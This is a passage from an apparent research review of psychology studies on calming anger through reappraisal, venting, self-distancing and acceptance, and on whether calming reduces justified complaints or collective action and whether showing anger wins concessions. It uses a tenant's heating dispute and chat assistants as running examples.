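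The effect also almost disappeared in studies where parents, teachers, peers or other observers rated the participants. If an angry tenant only wants to sleep tonight, the tenant's own report is the right measure, but it is a poor guide to how the next phone call to the letting agent will go.

The exercises that did best worked on people's thoughts as well as their bodies. One example is loving-kindness meditation, in which people practise goodwill towards others. Soothing therefore often includes some reinterpretation. An adviser who wants to leave the tenant's opinion of the agent unchanged can probably expect less from a breathing exercise alone, although the studies differed in many other ways that might explain part of the difference in results.

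Kjærvik and Bushman advise against running to get rid of anger. Jogging made people angrier on average (g = 0.71), but ball games and physical education classes made them less angry, perhaps because play is enjoyable. The near-zero average for arousing activities therefore includes some that reduce anger and some that increase it. A more recent meta-analysis of children and adolescents, *Effects of different types of physical exercise interventions on aggressive behavior*, found that exercise reduced anger by 0.64 standard deviations across 12 studies with 1,709 participants, though the results varied widely.

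Building up calm in advance may not keep people from getting angry when provoked. In *Joy and compassion as prosocial antidotes to aggression*, roughly 150 participants did a joy exercise, a compassion exercise or a control task before the researchers provoked them. Anger then rose by similar amounts in all three groups.

### Venting

Many people believe that letting anger out gets rid of it. Catharsis theory, which goes back to Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud, treats anger as pressure that builds up until a person releases it. Bushman (2002) tested the theory on 600 students in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* Each student wrote a short essay on abortion and got it back with very low marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!", supposedly from another student. A third of them then hit a punching bag while thinking about this critic, whose photograph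 was on a screen. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly for two minutes.

The students rated their anger on 15 adjectives. They also played a reaction-time game against the critic, choosing the volume and length of the noise blast the critic would hear after losing a round. Those who had thought about the critic were the angriest and gave the harshest blasts. On both measures, they scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the students who had sat quietly. Students who had thought about fitness were about as angry as those who had sat quietly.

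Bushman concluded that doing nothing works better than venting. His data support this for hitting a bag while brooding on the offender, but no group brooded without hitting anything, so he could not fully separate the effect of hitting from that of brooding. The anger was also mild. Even the angriest group's average answer was 2 ("a little") on a scale from 1 to 5. When Kjærvik and Bushman later pooled seven effects of punching or kicking an object, they found a slight average reduction in anger, but the true effect could easily be zero. The evidence that venting fails to reduce anger is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes anger worse.

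Nobody in these experiments wrote to a company or complained to a chatbot, but Bushman describes an earlier experiment, by Rusting and Nolen-Hoeksema in 1998, that comes closer. Students read about a professor who treated a student unfairly and imagined being that student. Some then wrote for 20 minutes about their own thoughts and feelings, while others wrote about neutral subjects such as the layout of the local post office. Those who wrote about their thoughts and feelings ended up angrier. A tenant who spends 20 minutes typing about how the agent's behaviour feels is doing something similar. The experiment did not test writing like a list of dates and broken promises, which also makes the tenant think about the agent, but in a different way.

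The target of the anger may also matter. Bushman cites a 1977 review by Geen and Quanty, who concluded that venting can lower bodily arousal only if people direct it at the person who provoked them and do not expect retaliation. Venting at a substitute did not lower arousal, and venting at anyone did not reduce later aggression. For a tenant angry at a letting agent, a chatbot is a substitute target. Venting at the agent would meet the first condition, but a tenant whose lease is up for renewal can't easily rule out retaliation.

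Research outside the laboratory also suggests that aggression is linked more strongly to harmful ways of handling emotion than to helpful ones. *Emotion Regulation and Aggression* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2025) combined 171 studies with more than 250,000 participants. People who relied on strategies that psychologists regard as maladaptive, such as brooding, were more aggressive (a correlation of 0.33). Those who relied on adaptive strategies were only slightly less aggressive (−0.09), and that link was no longer statistically significant after a correction for publication bias. These correlations cannot show whether brooding makes people aggressive or aggressive people brood more.

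### Looking on from a distance

If brooding keeps anger alive, people who have been wronged have a problem, because they can hardly deal with the wrong without thinking about it. Kross, Ayduk and Mischel (2005), in *When asking "why" does not hurt*, suspected that the effect of thinking about it depends on the viewpoint. They asked people to recall an encounter that had made them angry. Participants either relived the scene through their own eyes (self-immersion) or watched it from outside (self-distancing), and they focused either on what they had felt or on why they had felt it. The tenant, for instance, could relive the second afternoon spent waiting for the engineer or watch it as if it were happening to someone else, and could ask either question from either viewpoint.

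Kross and colleagues expected that people who asked "why" from a distance could think about the episode without getting upset again, and two experiments supported this. In the second, the technique helped because people thought about the event more abstractly. This is a problem for a complainant, who needs concrete details such as the dates of the missed visits, but the tenant could write the dates down before stepping back. The technique also worked about as well for unresolved conflicts as for resolved ones. That helps someone waiting for a repair, but it also means they can become calm while nothing has been done about the problem.

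People in the 2005 experiments recalled old episodes, whereas *Flies on the wall are less aggressive* (Mischkowski, Kross and Bushman, 2012) tested whether people could distance themselves moments after a provocation. According to Healio's *'Self-distancing' effective at reducing anger in the moment* (2012), students solved anagrams and read the answers aloud while an experimenter kept interrupting. The last interruption began, "Look, this is the third time I have to say this!" Afterwards, 30 students replayed the scene from a distance, 28 relived it through their own eyes, and 36 received no instruction about how to think of it. Distancing reduced angry feelings and aggressive thoughts, the latter measured with a word-completion task.

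In another test, participants who distanced themselves after a partner provoked them behaved less aggressively than those who had received no instruction. Ohio State University's *Self-distancing can help people calm aggressive reactions, study finds* takes this as a sign that people tend to relive a provocation unless someone suggests otherwise. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, the researchers also considered distancing more practical than distraction, because people often cannot distract themselves when they have to keep dealing with whoever provoked them. The tenant is in that position because the agent still has to send an engineer.

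Later tests have been less impressive. *Self-Distancing as a Strategy to Regulate Affect and Aggressive Behavior in Athletes* (Michel-Kröhler, Kaurin and colleagues, 2021) had 40 athletes play a reaction-time game against a fictitious opponent, once from a self-distanced viewpoint and once from a self-immersed one. They were less aggressive and reported less negative feeling when they distanced themselves, but there was no neutral round, so it is unclear whether distancing calmed them or immersion upset them. The same problem affects *The effectiveness of self-distanced versus self-immersed reflections among adults* (Murdoch, Chapman and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 25 experiments with 2,397 participants. Distancing had an average advantage of 0.19 standard deviations over immersion, but the researchers considered the evidence too low in quality to be sure of it.

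The test most directly relevant to grievances is a preregistered experiment in *Re-appraising stressors from a distance* (Nasarudin, Moeck and Koval, 2023). In it, 355 American adults recalled an unresolved conflict with a partner, friend or relative, then wrote about it. Half wrote as "I", and half wrote from a distance, using "you", "he", "she" or their own name. Distanced writing made people feel more serene but did not reduce their negative feelings any more than writing as "I" did.

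Nasarudin and colleagues also asked participants how important the conflict was and how responsible somebody else was for it. Distancing had no detectable effect on either answer. It only led people to see the event as more advantageous to them. This result fits Archer and Mills's argument that self-distancing preserves the judgement that something wrong happened. However, after writing, participants in both groups held themselves more responsible for the conflict than before. That may well be fair in a quarrel between friends, but asking the tenant to reflect on the dispute might have the same effect, even though the tenant has little to feel responsible for.

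### Couples who wrote as a neutral observer

Finkel, Slotter and colleagues (2013), in *A brief intervention to promote conflict reappraisal*, tried a longer-lasting version with married couples. Some couples spent three seven-minute sessions writing about their disagreements from the viewpoint of a neutral third party. Marital quality normally declines over the years. OnFiction's *Writing can improve relationships* (2013) reports that the decline stopped among couples who did the exercise and continued among the others until the study ended at 24 months. The exercise seems to have helped by reducing distress over conflict.

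This effect lasted a long time for 21 minutes of writing, and an independent replication would make it more convincing. *Love Together, Parent Together (L2P2)* describes a planned feasibility study of the exercise with parents of young children, mainly to test whether the method is practical. Stanford SPARQ's *Save Your Marriage One Argument at a Time* recommends the exercise for relationships that are not already in serious trouble.

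Marriage favours calming more than a dispute with a letting agent does. Both spouses usually want the relationship to last, and couples in this study did the exercise together, whereas the tenant would do it alone. The wording of the exercise is still useful outside marriage because it doesn't presume who is right. A neutral observer of the heating dispute might well conclude that the tenant is right. Asking the tenant to imagine how the agent feels, by contrast, encourages the tenant to excuse the agent.

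### What counts as success

In most of these experiments, the researchers staged the wrong themselves. The harsh essay marks came from a student who did not exist, and the rude experimenter was following a script. Staging the insult means that all participants meet the same one and nobody suffers lasting harm, but it also leaves nothing to put right. The students in Bushman's experiment could only respond with a blast of noise, and could not ask for a second marker or report the critic. A student who chose a quiet blast might have given up on revenge or might have decided that the essay deserved its marks, and the score would be the same in either case.

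Finkel and colleagues studied married couples with real conflicts, but they measured the quality of the marriage. A wife could report a happier marriage because her husband started doing the washing-up or because she stopped minding that he never did it. Nasarudin and colleagues asked about blame, which is closer to measuring the grievance itself, but they did not ask whether anyone went on to demand an apology.

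Researchers could better test how calming affects complaints by treating some participants unfairly and others fairly, calming half of each group, and then giving everyone a complaint form. They could check whether calmed participants made fewer justified complaints, and whether those complaints still named the right person, the broken rule and a remedy. A good calming technique would reduce unfounded complaints without reducing or weakening justified ones. Almost none of the research on calming measures these effects, so a large reduction in anger doesn't by itself show that a technique is good for someone with a justified complaint.

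### From exercises to chat assistants

None of the experiments above used a language model as the adviser, so they apply to chat assistants only by analogy. The closest figure is Kjærvik and Bushman's −0.40 for calming activities led by a digital device, which was not reliably different from the figures for therapists and trainers. But those activities were exercises such as meditation and relaxation, which don't address whether the agent broke a promise. A chat assistant can comment on the tenant's account of the dispute, so it could help more than a relaxation app, but it could also mislead the tenant about what happened.

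Self-distancing probably transfers best to AI assistants. The experimenters gave only a short instruction, which an assistant could give in one sentence. Participants then worked out for themselves why they were angry, and nobody told them that the other side had a good excuse. An assistant that suggests the agent may be waiting for a contractor goes further, because it supplies an explanation as well as a viewpoint. Evidence that stepping back helps people doesn't show that an assistant's guessed explanation would help them too.

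The effect of letting a user vent may depend on what the assistant asks. If it keeps asking how the missed appointments made the tenant feel, the conversation resembles the writing task that left students angrier, and sycophantic agreement might make matters worse. If it asks when the engineer was due and what the agent said afterwards, the tenant still gets to talk about the wrong and has the start of a complaint. Shu and colleagues (2021) note that psychologists studying human helpers have found neither comfort nor practical advice to be better overall, and think that each suits different situations.

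### Wrongs that someone can still put right

The value of reappraisal seems to depend partly on how much control a person has over the situation. Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013), in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*, measured 170 people's skill at reappraisal, their level of depression, and how severe and controllable their recent stresses had been. People who were good at reappraisal tended to be less depressed when their stress was uncontrollable, but more depressed when it was controllable.

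A stress is controllable in this sense if the person can change the situation as well as their own reaction to it. A widow cannot undo her husband's death, so changing how she thinks about it may be her only relief. The tenant cannot mend the boiler or force the agent to act, but can write a letter, set a deadline and go to the council, and each step makes a repair more likely. Most wrongs that people bring to a complaints department are controllable to this extent, because somebody can fix them and may do so if pressed.

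*Psychological Resilience*, a later review, reports a similar pattern in several studies. Reappraisal was associated with greater resilience when people had little control over their troubles, but had no association or a negative one when they had more control. The review suggests that reappraisal reduces negative feeling, which may also reduce the motivation to change the situation. Ford and Troy (2019) allow for such cases in their account of reappraisal's drawbacks. They distinguish its failure to make people feel better from its failure to serve their practical aims, so a technique can make people feel better without serving those aims.

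The finding by Troy and colleagues is suggestive but limited. They measured people's ability to reappraise, which someone can have without using it on a particular problem. The outcome was depression, which is very different from getting a refund or a repaired boiler. The researchers also didn't assign people to be good or bad at reappraisal, so some other difference between them might explain the result. A study of 170 people is too small to support advice never to look on the bright side of a fixable problem.

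How much control a tenant has also changes during a dispute. Once the tenant has sent the letter and given the agent five days, there may be nothing more to do until the deadline passes, so calming down is unlikely to harm the complaint much. Advising the tenant to calm down is riskier before the letter is sent. An adviser can also give the tenant more control. A tenant who believes that nobody can make the landlord act might sensibly try to accept a cold flat, but would have less reason to if someone explained how to report the landlord to the council.

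The weak point in the argument is the inference that people who feel better will do less. Troy and colleagues did not record whether the skilled reappraisers had left their problems unsolved, so the reappraisers' higher depression scores are consistent with that inference but don't confirm it. *Psychological Resilience* cites more direct evidence from studies of political action during an election and health precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic, which examined what people did as well as how they felt.

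## Studies of whether people who calm down still act

A tenant who calms down may write a better letter about the heating, or not write one at all. Psychologists have studied this mainly in politics, where many people are upset about the same event and researchers can ask what they plan to do. People who manage their feelings well tend to plan slightly less action. But when researchers instructed people to see an upsetting event more calmly, it hardly changed what those people planned to do.

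### Two ways reappraisal can go wrong

People who try reappraisal often do not feel better. In laboratory studies that Ford and Troy cite, between a third and a half of participants felt worse after trying to reappraise than when they responded naturally. In a diary study, nearly half of those who tried it on their most stressful event of the day rated their success below the middle of the scale. Ford and Troy think reappraisal may be especially likely to backfire when one person tries it on another, because it then depends on the helper's skill and the other person's receptiveness. So an assistant that offers an angry tenant a kinder view of the agent may only annoy the tenant.

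Others feel better but end up worse off. Ford and Troy cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People who used reappraisal to reduce feelings such as moral outrage accepted more unfair offers, which Ford and Troy think probably made them easier to exploit. But in a single round, accepting a poor offer earns more than rejecting it. Rejecting it is worthwhile only if the other player learns from the rejection, as a letting agent might. Ford and Troy also say that people who play down a partner's aggression may be more likely to stay in an abusive relationship.

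### Anger as a motive for collective action

Calming people can reduce action only if their anger was helping to drive it. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 182 effects from research on why people join protests and similar action. A sense of injustice predicted action, more strongly when researchers measured feelings such as anger than when they measured only the judgement that something was unfair. People were also more likely to act if they identified with the group and believed that action could work. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) updated the analysis, added moral conviction as a fourth motive, and still found a link between injustice and action.

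In the 2008 analysis, injustice predicted action better when the grievance concerned a particular issue or event than when it concerned a lasting disadvantage such as discrimination. Two missed repair visits are a particular event, so anger may matter more to the tenant's complaint than to many political causes.

Emotions other than anger also move people to act. PsyPost's *Beyond the stereotype* describes survey research on Black women in the United States in which anger about money was associated with high-risk political action. For the 2016 election, however, anger was associated with undemanding forms of participation and fear with more demanding ones. Similarly, worry about a child's health might lead a tenant to write to the agent even after the tenant's anger has gone.

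### Clinton voters after the 2016 election

*Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Ford, Feinberg and colleagues, 2018) tested the link between calming and action in six samples totalling 1,552 Hillary Clinton voters. The researchers asked about actions such as protesting, donating and volunteering, and later added easier ones such as posting on social media and following political news. The table gives the link between reappraisal and action in standard deviations. A figure of −0.27 means people one standard deviation higher in reappraisal were, on average, 0.27 standard deviations lower in action.

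| Participants | Reappraisal | Action | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 students, November 2016 | Use since the election | Already taken | −0.27 |
| 222 online workers, late 2016 | Use in the week after the election | Planned up to the inauguration | −0.15 |
| 145 of the same workers, January 2017 | Same answers as before | Taken since the first survey | −0.09 (not significant) |
| 285 online workers, March 2017 | Success while watching news about Trump | Planned for the rest of 2017 | −0.28 |
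| 305 online workers, March 2017 | Same | Same | −0.22 |
| 305 online workers, June 2017 | Same | Same | −0.19 |
| 295 online workers, June 2017 | Same | Same | −0.13 |

The links were all in the same direction, and they remained similar when the researchers controlled for age, gender, ethnicity and social class. The pattern was much the same for anger as for a combined measure of shame, disgust, regret, sadness and worry. But the figures cannot show that reappraisal reduced anyone's will to act, because a voter who was less troubled by the result would have found it easier to take a mild view of it and would also have had less reason to protest.

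The two June samples addressed this problem because Ford and colleagues also randomly assigned people to reappraise or to respond naturally. The reappraisal groups read suggestions such as "When we look back on this in 20 years, it will be a blip." The others read instructions to immerse themselves in their feelings. Reappraisal moderately reduced negative emotion, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, but it did not lower planned action. On a scale that added up eight kinds of action, the reappraisal group averaged 16.5 against 14.9 in the first experiment and 16.9 against 16.6 in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. In the first experiment, one suggestion described the experience as a "wake-up call", which might itself have encouraged action. Ford and colleagues dropped that suggestion from the second experiment, and the two groups' plans were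 still about the same.

Ford and colleagues nevertheless see a trade-off in these experiments. The instructions reduced negative emotion, and people with less negative emotion planned less action. Combining the two steps gives an indirect effect of between −0.06 and −0.09 standard deviations. Groups of about 150 people are too small to rule out an overall drop of that size. However, the link between negative emotion and planned action is only a correlation. People who cared a great deal about politics would probably have been more upset by the clip and planned more action anyway.

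Ford and colleagues suggest that the expected overall drop in planned action did not appear because the instructions also made some people more inclined to act. Someone told to feel less upset may want to assert their independence or prove that they are still a good citizen. This may be right, but the experiments did not measure it. A simpler explanation is that feeling somewhat less negative had little effect on what people planned to do.

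### Daily politics

A later paper, *The Political is Personal* (Ford, Feinberg and colleagues, 2023), covered ordinary political news instead of one election, and included Democrats, Republicans and independents instead of only Clinton voters. In the first of two diary studies, 198 Americans filled in 2,167 daily surveys over two weeks. In the second, 811 people filled in 12,790 over three weeks in late 2019, during the investigation that led to Donald Trump's first impeachment. Each day, participants in both studies named a political event they had been thinking about and reported their feelings about it, how they had handled those feelings, their well-being, and their motivation to take political action.

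On days when people felt worse about politics, they had lower well-being but more motivation to act. On days when they succeeded at reappraisal or distraction, they had higher well-being but less motivation. These links were small. Each extra point of success at reappraisal was associated with 0.07 of a point less motivation in the first study and 0.02 in the second. For distraction, the figures were 0.10 and 0.03.

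Comparing the same person on different days has an advantage over the 2018 surveys, because a lifelong interest in politics cannot explain why someone was more motivated to act on one day than on another. The day's news still could, since a minor story is easier to put into perspective than a major one and also gives people less to protest about. The diaries also offer little evidence that being good at reappraisal makes someone passive in general. People who were more successful at it across the whole period were not reliably less motivated than others in either study.

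The paper then reports two experiments using political footage. The footage came from popular programmes such as Tucker Carlson Tonight and The Rachel Maddow Show, according to the University of Toronto Scarborough, where Ford works. In the first experiment, 922 people watched either political footage or something neutral, and the political footage raised every negative emotion the researchers measured. In the second, 1,277 people watched political footage after being told to reappraise, distract themselves, accept their emotions, or do nothing to manage them. Reappraisal and distraction both lowered negative emotion, and lower negative emotion was associated with greater well-being and less motivation to act.

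The paper's abstract describes the experiments as causal support for the diary findings. They are good evidence that political news upsets people and that these techniques make them less upset. The indirect effects on motivation have the same weakness as in 2018, because the link between emotion and motivation is a correlation between people's answers after the clip. That correlation was also weaker for specific plans than for general motivation. In the first experiment, negative emotions correlated with motivation at 0.33 to 0.43, with the stated likelihood of collective action at 0.20 to 0.27, and with the stated likelihood of individual action at only 0.13 to 0.16. The last range is probably the most relevant to a bank complaint, which is an individual act.

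*Correction to Ford et al. (2023)* (2023), published in September, changes only the third author's university affiliation. One online copy of its database record is wrongly labeled "Retraction of Publication".

Another team has since reported a similar pattern. *Political Is Personal* (Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar, 2026) surveyed 1,188 people in five waves around the 2024 US election. Those who managed their emotions successfully had better well-being but weaker intentions to act. This result makes it less likely that the earlier correlations were peculiar to the Trump presidency, but it doesn't show what caused them.

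### Accepting the anger

If reappraisal weakens the motive to act by reducing the emotion, a person might do better to accept the emotion. In psychology, acceptance means noticing a feeling and treating it as a natural response without trying to change it. A tenant practising it would think "I am furious about this, and that is understandable", and would not look for a kinder explanation of the agent's conduct.

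*The Political is Personal* (Feinberg and Ford, 2020), an early version of the 2023 paper, reported that people who successfully accepted their emotions had better well-being with no loss of political action. This finding came only from the larger diary study. The published abstract omits it, but the published supplement includes the analysis, and the result largely holds up. When all four strategies were considered together, acceptance had no detectable link with motivation to act. It was linked with better psychological well-being, but when a person's own days were compared, each extra point of success went with only 0.01 of a point more well-being. The link with physical well-being was not significant.

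In the same analysis, acceptance had no detectable link with how much negative emotion people felt. People who accepted their emotions may have stayed motivated because they were still angry. In the later experiment, people told to accept their emotions reported less anger, disgust, sadness and outrage than those who did nothing to manage them. These reductions were associated with weaker motivation, as they were for reappraisal, which is consistent with this explanation. Acceptance therefore seems to preserve motivation only to the extent that it leaves the emotion in place.

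Ford still recommends it to people who want to stay politically engaged. Another advantage for someone with a grievance is that it does not require reinterpreting what happened. An assistant can tell the tenant that anger makes sense after 19 days without heating, and then ask what the tenant wants from the agent.

### Friendly contact and false expectations

People can also lose the motive to act because they come to trust the other side. *The Irony of Harmony* (Saguy, Tausch and colleagues, 2009) studied this in groups with unequal power. In one experiment, the researchers gave one group control over a reward that both groups wanted, then had the groups talk about either what they had in common or how they differed. After talking about what they had in common, members of the weaker group paid less attention to the inequality and expected the stronger group to share the reward more fairly.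 The stronger group shared it less fairly than they expected.

Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Arab citizens of Israel. Those with more positive contact with Jews had warmer attitudes towards them and saw them as fairer, and people who saw them as fairer were less likely to support social change. The survey cannot rule out that people who already thought Jews were fair made more Jewish friends. The experiment is more persuasive because it compared what people expected with what they then received, which studies of reappraisal rarely do.

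This gives the tenant reason to be wary of an assistant that dwells on common ground. The tenant and the agent may both want the flat in good repair, and mentioning this may make the letter easier for the agent to accept, but it does not make the agent any more likely to have booked an engineer. A tenant who feels friendlier towards the agent can guard against disappointment by keeping the deadline in the letter.

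### Conflicts in which people should back down

Less action is sometimes an improvement. In *Can Emotion Regulation Change Political Attitudes in Intractable Conflicts?*, Halperin, Porat and colleagues (2013) studied Israelis' views of the conflict with the Palestinians. Some participants learned to reappraise, and then all participants received information about the conflict designed to make them angry. Those who had learned to reappraise supported conciliatory policies more and aggressive ones less. A second study replaced the laboratory material with a real event, the Palestinians' bid for recognition at the United Nations. The same difference appeared a week after the training and remained five months later, and lower negative emotion helped to explain it.

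The samples were small, and the outcome was again what people said they supported. Still, five months is a long time for the effect of a brief training to last. The result is also hard to describe as a loss of will, because the participants still cared about the conflict but favoured a different way of dealing with it. Separated parents arguing over who collects the children might benefit in the same way, since they have to keep making arrangements with each other and an aggressive message could make the next arrangement harder.

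Halperin and colleagues calmed members of the more powerful side and asked how that side should treat the weaker one, whereas the tenant is on the weaker side. Calming the stronger party also doesn't always help the weaker one. Ford and colleagues describe an experiment with a bargaining task like the ultimatum game, in which people who used reappraisal when making offers made more unfair ones because they felt less guilt and remorse. Similarly, a letting agent who learns to feel less guilty about missed appointments may keep missing them.

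### From politics to a complaint

None of these studies followed anyone with a complaint against a bank or an employer, and most measured intentions. Intentions are some evidence of later action. In the 2018 research, people's plans had a correlation of 0.64 with what they said they had done about eight weeks later. But reappraisal was more weakly linked to those later reports than to the plans, and the weaker link was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the main test.

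A complaint also differs from a protest in what the person stands to gain. One more protester rarely changes a policy, so people need some other reason to turn up, and anger can supply it. The tenant still has a reason to complain after the anger has passed, because the flat is still cold. But for a customer whose bank has wrongly taken £4, an hour on the phone is worth more than the refund, and annoyance may be the only thing that makes the call seem worthwhile. If so, calming people down would discourage small, justified complaints the most. The loss to each customer is trivial, but a bank that made the same error on 100,000 accounts would keep £400,000 if nobody complained.

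A grievance at work can be both personal and collective. An employee who has not received her overtime pay has a personal reason to complain. If the employer has underpaid the whole department, she may also have to decide whether to join her colleagues in a group complaint. The research on anger and collective action applies more directly to that decision than to her individual complaint.

How an assistant calms someone may matter too. The evidence linking reappraisal to weaker plans came mostly from people who had found a milder view on their own. Telling the tenant to look at things differently is closer to the instructions in the 2018 experiments, which made people feel somewhat better but didn't change their plans. This suggests that a user who is openly told to calm down may well complain anyway. If Ford and colleagues are right that such instructions provoke some people into asserting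 themselves, a less obvious approach could be riskier, because a user who adopts the assistant's excuse for the agent as their own conclusion has no instruction to resist.

Assistants also reduce the motivation needed to complain. The Clinton voters were planning months of activity, which requires a feeling that lasts or keeps coming back. With an assistant, the tenant can turn a list of dates into a firm letter in a few minutes, before the anger fades. A calm person might then send a complaint that previously only a furious one would have bothered to write. No experiment has yet compared how many people go on to complain after an assistant has calmed them, drafted the letter for them, or done both.

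## Experiments and dispute records on whether expressing anger gets results

A tenant who has decided to complain must still decide how much anger to show. Negotiation researchers have found that the target may take anger as a sign that the other person will not give way, and offer more to avoid a breakdown in talks. They have also found that anger can make the target angry, and therefore likelier to offer less or stop replying. In laboratory experiments, people who badly need a deal have mostly given way to anger, but it seems less effective in records of real disputes.

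### Giving way to an angry buyer

Van Kleef (2004), in *Emotion in social conflict*, tested the two effects against each other. In one experiment, 128 students in Amsterdam each bargained by computer over the price, warranty and service contract for a batch of mobile phones they were selling. Good terms earned them points towards a lottery, but only sellers who reached a deal could enter it. The buyer was a computer program that made everyone the same six offers. After three of the rounds, the seller read a note about what the buyer planned to offer next, supposedly without the buyer knowing. Some notes also described the buyer as angry, others described the buyer as happy, and the rest gave only the planned offer.

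| Buyer's notes | Seller's average demand (out of 760 points) | Points the seller gave up, rounds 1 to 6 | Seller's own anger (1 to 5) | Seller's good impression of the buyer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 490 | 210 | 3.16 | 1.68 |
| No emotion | 540 | 173 | 2.48 | 2.75 |
| Happy | 553 | 122 | 1.95 | 3.55 |

Sellers who faced the angry buyer conceded the most, even though they were also the angriest and liked the buyer least. According to *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004), the published version of this research, a second experiment traced the concessions to "tracking", which means using the other side's emotion to estimate its limit. Sellers thought an angry buyer was near their limit, so they lowered their demands.

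These sellers had good reasons not to act on their anger, since they could not enter the lottery without a deal and had no other buyer. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) point out that well-known experiments on anger and concessions did not let negotiations end in an impasse, though real ones often do. A letting agent can leave the letter unanswered. The sellers also had no dealings with the buyer after the experiment, so their dislike had no consequences for the buyer. But the tenant still needs the agent to send an engineer after winning the argument.

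Anger can also alert the other side to a problem. According to Smith School of Business' *How Angry Negotiators Can Do You a Favour*, people who faced an angry negotiator asked for more information than people who faced a happy one, and found more terms that suited both sides. The angry negotiators took the larger share of the gain. However, people who complain are rarely happy, so a comparison with calm negotiators would be more useful here.

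### What the target stands to lose

Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), in *Get mad and get more than even*, predicted that anger would win concessions only from people who would do badly if the talks failed. Two experiments supported this. Bakadesuyo's *When does getting angry improve your negotiating ability*, a blog post that quotes the paper's abstract, describes both. In one, participants read about a negotiator who was either angry or not. In the other, pairs bargained face to face after the researchers advised one person in each pair to show either anger or no emotion. Anger made that person seem tough, which mattered only to counterparts who would do badly without a deal.

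If the agent can leave the heating unrepaired without consequences, an angry letter probably won't change their mind. Doing nothing becomes a poor option if it leads to a complaint to the council, however polite the letter is. The firm rewrite of the tenant's letter creates this pressure without anger, by setting a deadline and stating a consequence. Anger might still make the tenant seem more likely to carry out the threat, but these experiments did not compare an angry threat with a calm one.

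### Anger that seems out of place

In research by Hajo Adam and Jeanne Brett, moderate anger won larger concessions than either no anger or intense anger. Neuroscience News' *A Little Anger in Negotiations Pays* reports their explanation that moderate anger looks tough and intense anger looks inappropriate. In *Expressing anger in conflict* (2007), van Kleef and Stéphane Côté also linked inappropriate anger to smaller concessions. Rice Business' *When Is Anger Persuasive, And When Is It Just Off-Putting* adds that showing anger can harm long-term relationships even when it works.

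Association for Psychological Science's *Cultural Reactions to Anger Expression can Affect Negotiation Outcomes* describes experiments in which Asian and Asian American participants conceded less to an angry opponent than to an unemotional one. The researchers then told participants whether the study's rules allowed anger. Asian and Asian American participants conceded more to an angry opponent if told that anger was acceptable, and European Americans were less likely to concede if told that it was not. A brief statement of the rules changed the result, which suggests that the difference came from expectations about manners rather than a fixed trait. A firm's notice that staff will not tolerate rudeness might similarly affect how its employees treat angry customers, though the experiments did not involve complaints.

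The target of the anger also matters. Steinel (2007) and his co-authors examined the advice to separate the people from the problem, and found that negotiators won larger concessions when they were angry about an offer than when they were angry at the person who made it. Anger about an offer shows the reader where the writer's limit is, while a personal insult doesn't show the reader what to change. By this reasoning, "You are useless" is the worst line in the tenant's angry draft, and "NINETEEN DAYS" may help.

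Most of these experiments concerned money or terms of sale. Harinck and Van Kleef (2012) found that anger helped in conflicts over interests but provoked retaliation in conflicts over values. This seriously limits how well the results apply to quarrels between former partners, which can begin with an unpaid bill and turn into an argument about who is more selfish. An angry message might get the bill paid but probably won't get an apology for selfishness.

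### Anger the writer does not feel

*The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and van Kleef, 2013) compared faked anger with anger that negotiators had worked themselves up to feel. In a face-to-face experiment, the other side demanded more from negotiators who faked anger than from those who showed no emotion, because it trusted the fakers less. A second experiment, over video, had the same result. When negotiators felt the anger they showed, the other side thought they were tough and demanded less of them.

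Faking anger can also cause trouble after the deal. The four studies in *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* found that false anger brought little immediate benefit and a lasting disadvantage, which the researchers called "blowback". They were concerned that it could damage how people carry out an agreement and deal with each other later. A tenant who fakes anger to win a promise of repairs still depends on the agent to keep it.

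Some evidence suggests that expressing anger can get results. Eduardo Andrade and Teck-Hua Ho studied "emotion gaming", in which people hide or exaggerate a feeling to get a better deal. In a bargaining experiment described in Innovations Report's *Don’t Worry, be Angry*, exaggerated anger drew more generous offers, apparently because the person making the offer feared that an angry recipient would reject it and leave both with nothing. ScienceBlog's *Consumer anger pays off* reports that inflating emotions can also backfire. These results fit those of Côté and colleagues if exaggeration works only while the other side believes it.

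An assistant that makes a tenant's mild complaint furious is faking anger for the tenant. Fake anger is harder to spot in writing than on a face, so the property agent may be fooled at first. But the tenant may have to speak to the agent the next day, and will then sound nothing like the letter. Agents who receive many furious letters in the same polished style may also stop believing them, which would hurt tenants whose anger is real.

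An assistant that removes anger also misrepresents the user, but this is the safer error. In van Kleef's experiment, the unemotional buyer got less than the angry one but was received much better.

### Disputes between eBay buyers and sellers

In real disputes, unlike in these experiments, both sides are usually aggrieved before the talks start. Friedman, Anderson and colleagues, in *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* (2004), studied complaints that users of the auction site eBay took to SquareTrade, an online mediation company. One party filed a claim, the other replied, and the filer could then bring in a human mediator for $15. From 681 mediated cases, the researchers removed 217 in which the parties only wanted to change a feedback score, 93 in which nobody answered the claim, and 16 with an unclear result. Of the remaining 355, 42% ended in a settlement.

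The researchers measured anger in each side's opening comments with software that counts words such as "hate" and "pissed". Angry words were rare, at about three in every thousand for filers and four for respondents. But after accounting for the respondent's reputation, one more angry word in every hundred from the filer was associated with about 40% lower odds of a settlement. The simple correlation between the filer's anger and settlement was weak (−0.11), so other factors mostly decided these disputes.

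Filers' anger seems to have hurt their chances by provoking angry replies. Angry filers tended to get angry replies (a correlation of 0.49), which made settlement less likely. Once Friedman and colleagues accounted for those replies, they found no sign of an additional direct effect. Provoking anger in return is the second of van Kleef's two effects, which strategic considerations outweighed among his phone sellers but not here.

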